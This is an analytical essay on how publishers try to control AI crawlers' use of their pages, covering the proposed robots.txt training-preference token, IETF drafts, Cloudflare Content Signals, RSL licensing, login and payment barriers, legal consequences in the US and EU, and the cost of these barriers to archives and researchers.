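In July 2026 the European Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new AI search opt-out, with replies due by 28 August. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) reports that the Commission asked whether they would use it and what would influence their decision. The answers could determine whether the Commission accepts the opt-out as a solution or moves towards a fine. Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out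 is any use* (2026) argues that both options are unattractive, because publishers can lose clicks by staying in and visibility at the top of the page by leaving.

Low use of the switch would be hard to interpret. Publishers might be content to appear in AI answers, or they might want to leave but expect to lose too much by doing so. To tell which, the Commission would need to know what they expected to lose, which is presumably why it asked for their reasons.

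Five French publishing and digital-marketing organisations added a complaint on 29 October, after Google launched its AI answers in France in July. They say publishers still have no effective control over how Google uses their work. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that their public statement contains no traffic figures and that they have not published the complaint itself. The investigation was still open then, and the Commission has no legal deadline to finish it.

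## Can new signals or technical barriers supply what robots.txt lacks?

A Disallow line in robots.txt only asks a crawler not to fetch a page, so a site owner who wants readers from Google but does not want to supply training data has to work around the format. Engineers at some of the companies that run crawlers have proposed new lines that state what a company may do with a page after copying it, but these are still requests. Some owners have instead put up technical barriers, which also keep out visitors they would have welcomed.

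### Separating fetching from use

The IETF started the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group in early 2025. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) traces the effort partly to the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. Alissa Cooper formerly chaired the IETF and now runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. The group has adopted two drafts, one defining the uses an owner can refuse and the other explaining how to attach a refusal to a page. Adoption means that participants roughly agree on the approach, not that the drafts are finished.

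The second draft adds a Content-Usage line to robots.txt. In the version by Illyes and Thomson (2025), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, the small newspaper could write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y
```

A crawler first uses the Allow and Disallow lines to decide whether it may fetch a page. It then looks for the Content-Usage line with the longest matching path. It may fetch /about.html, but the newspaper asks that nobody train on it. It may also fetch /press/launch.html, and the newspaper allows training on that page. It should not fetch /drafts/budget.html, which has no usage preference because the draft attaches preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. This works if every crawler obeys, but a developer who bought the budget page from a disobedient scraper would find no stated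 objection to training.

A server can also send the preference in a header with the page, so a photo agency could mark individual pictures. The draft leaves it to others to define labels inside files and central registries of preferences.

Timing also limits the draft. A crawler applies the robots.txt file that was current when it fetched the page, so a new refusal covers a page only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again. It would not affect the newspaper's 2022 pages already in Common Crawl's archive.

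Defining the uses has been harder. *AI Preference Vocabulary* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) is meant to cover both the training and the use of AI models. According to Cooper, the group has nearly settled on a definition of AI training and, after more heated discussion, has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search. It is still arguing about grounding and other uses after training. One difficulty is that search engines also train models to rank pages, and chatbots increasingly return links. A definition based on the technology would therefore cover ordinary search, so the group has had to consider what the user sees.

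Even a finished vocabulary would have limits. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) acknowledges that a company will not know about a preference expressed in a format its software can't read. It also notes that a line in robots.txt shows only that the server sent the preference. A photographer whose work appears on the site may want something different.

By August 2026 the Content-Usage draft had lapsed and only its authors' own demonstrations used it, according to Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, so site owners had nothing they could use. The lapse doesn't mean the group has abandoned the idea, because Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them.

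### The shared training token

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, submitted a simpler proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. The site owner keeps the usual robots.txt group format but puts the name of a use, which Kelley calls a policy token, where a crawler's name would normally go. This requires no new kind of line in the file.

Reusing the old syntax is practical because every robots.txt parser can already read a User-agent group, whereas Google's software drops lines it doesn't recognise, as Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. A parser that doesn't recognise the token treats it as the name of another company's crawler and skips it. The token starts with two underscores because some parsers match names loosely and might otherwise confuse it with a real crawler's name, according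 to Kessler (2026) in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies*.

Suppose the newspaper replaces its GPTBot group with the token and keeps one exception, for press releases:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/free/
```

The file does not name ExampleBot, so the crawler uses the asterisk group to determine what to fetch. If its operator supports the token, the crawler also uses the token's group to determine what to train on.

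| Address | May ExampleBot fetch it? | Newspaper's preference on training |
|---|---|---|
| /about.html | Yes | Against |
| /press/launch.html | Yes | In favour |
| /archive/1998.html | No | Against |
| /archive/free/1998.html | Yes | Against |

The longest matching path determines both answers, as in any robots.txt file. By using the Allow line, an owner states a preference in favour of training, which goes further than lifting a ban. An owner who wants to stay neutral about some pages has to be careful with it.

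The file does not stop a training crawler from visiting. Without a GPTBot group, the newspaper lets GPTBot fetch /about.html under the asterisk group and has to trust OpenAI not to train on the copy. Under the old file, the newspaper could have caught a breach in its server log. It would do better to keep the GPTBot group and add the token.

An asterisk group also doesn't count as a statement about training. If the newspaper deleted the token's group and wrote "Disallow: /" under the asterisk, every crawler that follows robots.txt would stay away, but the newspaper would have expressed no preference through Kelley's mechanism. Kessler reports that Kelley made the same point to the working group, saying that robots.txt files written before the proposal express no preference under it, however many crawlers they ban.

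That rule avoids treating an old technical ban as a view on AI, but it could hurt site owners in Europe. A broad Disallow line can plausibly count as a reservation of rights under EU copyright law, but a developer could now argue that an owner who objected to training would have used the token. That argument shouldn't succeed for pages copied before the token existed, and the draft covers only its own signal. Still, owners in the EU have a good reason to include both the Disallow line and the token.

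Google plans to connect the token to Google-Extended, its existing name for controlling Gemini's use of web pages. In a post quoted by Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, John Mueller of Google explains that an opt-out through the token will count as disallowing Google-Extended, unless the file names Google-Extended explicitly. In that case, the Google-Extended rule takes precedence. Because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding in the Gemini apps, the results may surprise an owner:

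| What robots.txt contains | Google may train Gemini on the site | Gemini apps may use the site for grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Token disallowed, Google-Extended not named | No | No |
| Token disallowed, Google-Extended disallowed | No | No |
| Token disallowed, Google-Extended allowed | Yes | Yes |

The newspaper can't let Gemini cite its articles without also letting Google train on them. Allowing Google-Extended permits both, even though the newspaper has refused training to everyone else. AI answers in Google Search have a separate switch in Search Console. PPC Land reports that this switch does not affect training, so an owner who objects to both training and AI answers in Search has to set both controls.

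### Who has promised to honour the token?

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Kelley described Anthropic's plans on the working group's mailing list. None of the four has announced that it has begun to honour the token.

| Company | Commitment | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Honour the token as it crawls | 1 February 2027 |
| Google | Treat the token as a ban on Google-Extended unless the file names Google-Extended | Early 2027 |
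| OpenAI | Honour the token and keep its existing controls | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Has started to build support | No date |
| Meta | None | None |

Google's announcement gives only the year, but Rijo found "early 2027" in a note that Google added to its crawler documentation the same day. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI promises another update when it has details. It has not explained which rule applies if the token's group and a GPTBot group disagree. Kelley wrote only that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft", though some reports, including Owen's *What the new AI scraping opt-out means for your content* (2026), say the company already honours the token.

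Reports also differ on Microsoft, because it is replacing an older control at the same time. Since 2023, Microsoft has treated NoArchive and NoCache tags in a page's code as limits on AI use. NoArchive is the tag that Blake Field deliberately left off his pages in 2004. *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google stopped using it in 2024. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) dates the retirement of the old tags to 1 February 2027, the day Microsoft starts to honour the new preferences. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) gives owners until 1 March to replace the old tags. From 15 December 2026, owners who still use the old tags can record a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027.

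Site owners who switch to Microsoft's new preferences gradually can lose protection during the change. According to Sasson, once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on the whole site. If the newspaper converts its front page first, its archive loses NoArchive protection until the newspaper converts those pages too.

Unlike Google, Microsoft lets site owners refuse training while still allowing grounding. Another setting lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page for grounding but keeps the page out of the service Microsoft sells to other businesses. This difference suggests that Google's combined control is a product design choice rather than a technical necessity.

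Meta has not committed to reading the token, though according to Abu-Fadel one of its spokespeople, Andy Stone, posted on X that Meta was strongly in favour of letting publishers state their preferences.

### Objections to the token

Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone can submit a draft, and Cooper counts over 1,000 submissions a year. The working group has not yet decided whether to adopt Kelley's draft or merge it into the Content-Usage draft. Alex Springer, the technical lead of SPUR, a publishers' coalition that develops standards, objected that the companies had backed the draft before the working group reviewed it. In remarks reported by Abu-Fadel, he called this "the antithesis" of how standards work.

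Cooper in effect replies that formal status may not matter. If the largest search and AI companies read the token and owners write it, the token will become the normal way to refuse training. The history of robots.txt supports her, since the file governed search crawling for 28 years before it became a formal standard. Kelley's proposal started with four large developers willing to read the signal, whereas the publishers behind ACAP had a detailed specification but no major search engine that would act on it. But the comparison also supports Springer's complaint about the process, because the companies that run the crawlers are once again choosing what owners can ask for.

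His other objection is that the draft, as he reads it, permits training unless a publisher opts out. A file without the token expresses no preference, which is not the same as permission. But developers already train on pages whose owners have stayed silent, and EU law generally allows it, so in practice he has a point. In the United States, the token could even weaken the legal position of publishers who don't use it. Under the reasoning in *Field v. Google*, a single well-publicised opt-out makes it easier for a developer to argue that a large publisher knew how to refuse, though not that a hobbyist who has never heard of robots.txt did.

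Cooper's main criticism is that the token covers only training. Google and Microsoft run almost all of the web search market, and she argues that they could have used the working group's definition of search to let owners allow search but refuse training. Meanwhile, much of the industry's attention has moved to what happens after training. Kelley's draft borrows a definition of training as using a page to change a generative model's learned parameters. A chatbot that fetches an article to answer a question does not train on it in this sense, so the token doesn't apply, even if the answer replaces a visit to the newspaper.

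The working group was closest to settling the training opt-out, and waiting for agreement on those other uses would have delayed it. That is a reasonable case for starting with training, but a less convincing reason for Google to tie grounding to the Google-Extended token anyway.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent websites, called the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to avoid buying pages from scrapers or using Common Crawl. He allowed that it gave publishers "one other arrow". A month earlier, Springer had noted the temptation to get pages from third parties. *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports his point that a company can get articles quickly with free credits from services such as Exa and Parallel, while negotiating a licence takes much longer.

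A signal about how a page may be used could cover bought data better than one about whether it may be fetched, because a developer can check a use signal without crawling the page. The developer would have to know where each page came from and look up the site's token before training. So far, none of the four developers has promised to do this for data it did not collect itself. A photographer's picture on someone else's site would also still be covered by that site's preference rather than the photographer's.

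*One Signal, Three Decisions* (Phillips, 2026) stresses that owners have no way to verify that a company has kept its word. Server logs can show whether crawlers are likely to see a new line in robots.txt soon. ScalePost, a company that tracks AI traffic, recorded about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers in 30 days, on just over 50 publisher properties. Requests for robots.txt made up 0.15% of the total, an average of nearly 1,000 a day for each property. The crawlers are reading the file often enough to find the token, but the logs don't show what happens to the copies.

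### Adding legal terms to the file

Cloudflare tried to give a signal more legal weight a year earlier. In September 2025 it published Content Signals, a set of terms that owners can place in robots.txt along with a line that software can read. The newspaper could write:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

A third signal, ai-input, covers grounding. An owner who omits it, as here, neither grants nor refuses permission for that use. The search signal covers links and short extracts but not AI summaries, so an owner who uses these definitions can make the distinction Cooper wanted. Cloudflare (2025) planned to add the two signals shown here to the files of customers who had already chosen its anti-training setting, which covered more than 3.8 million domains.

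The accompanying terms, written as comments, begin "As a condition of accessing this website, you agree to abide by" the signals. They add that any restriction is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive. The reservation is the stronger of the two statements, because an owner in Europe can reserve rights without anybody's agreement. The line "ai-train=no" is also easy for software to read and explicit about the use, which removes the doubt about whether a rule on fetching also covers mining. A developer could still reply that its crawler was not programmed to recognise the line.

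As a contract, the text has the same weakness as terms linked at the bottom of a web page, since crawlers skip comments and nobody clicks to accept. It looks more like an offer than a bare "Disallow: /" does, because it makes pages available for search on the condition that nobody trains on them. The site owner would still have to show that the crawler's operator accepted the terms and deal with the argument that copyright law preempts the contract claim. Sending the file to the operator would help prove that the operator knew the terms.

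Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in the same month, lets site owners set a price for the use of their pages. Its supporters included Reddit and Ziff Davis, both of which were already suing AI developers. The owner adds a License line to robots.txt that points to a separate file of machine-readable terms. In that file, the owner can allow some uses for free, ask for credit, or charge for each page crawled or each time an AI system uses a page in an answer. A related organisation, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for many sites at once, much as a collecting society does for songwriters.

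Publishing a price does not oblige anyone to pay it. A developer whose crawler ignores the License line has not accepted RSL's terms, just as it would not have accepted a browsewrap. But a developer that obtains a licence through the system has clearly agreed to that licence's terms, and a record of paid licences would show that a market for training data exists. Some judges may count that market when they consider fair use. The collective could matter more to small sites than the format does, because a local newspaper has little to offer a large developer on its own.

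None of these signals prevents a company from ignoring them and crawling the page. Cloudflare, which sells protection against bots, advises site owners to combine its signals with firewall rules.

### Barriers that stop a request

The simplest barrier is a server rule that refuses a crawler by name or network address. In July 2025 Cloudflare made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers, so they don't have to maintain their own list. A rule based on names fails against a crawler that identifies itself as Chrome, so commercial services also check how visitors behave. Sasson warns that these filters can mistakenly block AI crawlers that the owner's robots.txt allows, including search crawlers that would have sent the site readers.

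A login requires more effort from visitors. Falling referrals have led publishers to reconsider registration walls as a way to identify anonymous visitors, according to *As AI search shifts referrals, publishers revisit registration walls* (Guaglione, 2026). Reddit announced in October 2026 that it was moving towards a logged-in site as search traffic declined. A login also lets the owner limit how many pages each account opens, but a determined scraper can create many accounts, as hiQ's contractors did on LinkedIn.

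Cryptographic identification addresses a different problem, which is that anyone can borrow a crawler's name. An IETF working group called Web Bot Auth is developing a standard method:

1. The crawler's operator creates a pair of matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. The crawler uses the private key to sign each request.
3. The website's server uses the published key to check the signature.

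An impostor that calls itself GPTBot can't produce OpenAI's signature. If operators used a separate key for each crawler, an owner could also tell a company's search crawler from its training crawler, which Anthropic's published addresses don't allow. But signatures identify only crawlers whose operators choose to sign, so the owner still needs another way to catch a scraper that poses as a human reader.

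Signatures make it easier to charge for crawling, because the website knows whom to bill. In the system that Cloudflare began testing in July 2025, the server answers a crawler's request with a price and the code 402, "Payment Required". If the crawler's operator accepts, the crawler repeats the request with an agreement to pay, and the server sends the page.

The price an owner can charge for a page depends on what the same page costs elsewhere. Suppose the newspaper asks one cent per page for its 50,000 articles, or $500 for all of them. If a scraping service can get round the barrier for a tenth of a cent per page, a developer that doesn't care about permission can get them for $50, and copies in an old archive cost almost nothing. Better detection and the risk of a lawsuit both raise the scraper's costs, and therefore the price the newspaper can ask.

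### How does a barrier change the law?

Technical barriers matter in court partly because the operator of an unwelcome crawler has to do more to get past them. An operator can ignore robots.txt by simply requesting the page, but getting past a working barrier requires disguising the crawler, inventing an account or solving a test meant for people. Any of these acts gives the site owner something to prove beyond the fact that it objected to the crawling.

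| What the owner uses | What changes in the United States | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Training token or Content Signal | Clearer notice, but no barrier to circumvent | A clearer reservation of rights |
| Server refusal by name | Evasion may support a claim, though a weak check may not be enough | Further evidence of the owner's objection |
| Login with accepted terms | A contract, and a stronger case under computer-intrusion law | Pages are no longer open to everyone, so lawful access becomes an issue |
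| Payment demand | A contract with operators that agree to pay | A licence for operators that pay |

In the United States, a login helps site owners most. When a crawler's operator registers, it clicks to accept the site's terms, so the owner no longer has to argue that a browsewrap is binding. A login is also the kind of gate that the public profiles in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* lacked. A barrier can support a section 1201 claim if it actually controls access and has the copyright owner's authority. If a developer still claims fair use, the owner can at least argue that the developer obtained the copy unlawfully.

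In the EU, a paywall can keep out a research group that could ignore robots.txt. The exception for research organisations lets them ignore an opt-out, as LAION could in Kneschke's case, but like the commercial exception, it requires lawful access. The group can still subscribe and mine the pages it has paid to read, even if the subscription terms prohibit mining.

A barrier doesn't strengthen every claim. If the newspaper charges a cent per page and ExampleBot evades the charge on 10,000 pages, the lost fee is only $100, and a court might use the posted price to measure the damage. The barrier also gives the newspaper no new claim against a developer that bought the pages from whoever bypassed it, unless the newspaper can show that the developer took part. Its copyright claim against that developer is the same as before.

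### Who else is shut out?

The Internet Archive has already lost access because of AI training. In August 2025 Reddit said it would block the Wayback Machine from most of its pages, after finding that AI companies had taken Reddit posts from the Archive's copies. Reddit's reasoning is understandable, since blocking AI crawlers does little if they can get the same pages from a public archive. But the Archive can't save a discussion it can't fetch, and if the forum later deletes it, there may be no other copy. The Archive could ignore a robots.txt request if it decided that preservation justified doing so, but it can't make that choice when the server refuses access.

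Researchers lose access for similar reasons, and charges are harder on them than on large developers. At one cent per page, a university group studying five million pages would owe $50,000. A developer can spread its costs over a commercial product or negotiate a bulk licence. Cloudflare itself warned that restricting access to pages would put newer AI companies at an unfair disadvantage, since older ones had already trained on the open web. Barriers also make it harder to study how sites restrict crawlers. Hundreds of the popular sites in AnswerIndex's survey refused to let its software read robots.txt, so anyone relying on that file would not know what those owners wanted.

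Signed requests could make access easier or harder for archives and small search engines. They could use a signature to prove that they are not impostors, and site owners could let them in. But each owner, or the company that protects the site, would have to recognise the key, and a new crawler with an unfamiliar key may be blocked like a scraper. Cloudflare protects so many websites that its choice of which crawlers to trust could matter more than most owners' robots.txt files.

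Small sites can struggle to block crawlers, and blocking can also drive away readers. These sites have the least time to maintain filters, and those that rent space from a hosting service may have no control over the server. Cloudflare's free plan solves part of that problem but makes the site dependent on Cloudflare. Tests that check whether a visitor is human can turn away readers with old browsers or assistive software, and requiring a login turns away many more. If the small newspaper gets 700 visits a day from Google and nine in ten of those readers leave when asked to register, it keeps 70.

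A news site could leave today's news open and put only its archive behind a login. That would keep most of its readers, but training crawlers could still collect the new articles they keep coming back for, and Common Crawl probably copied the archive years ago.
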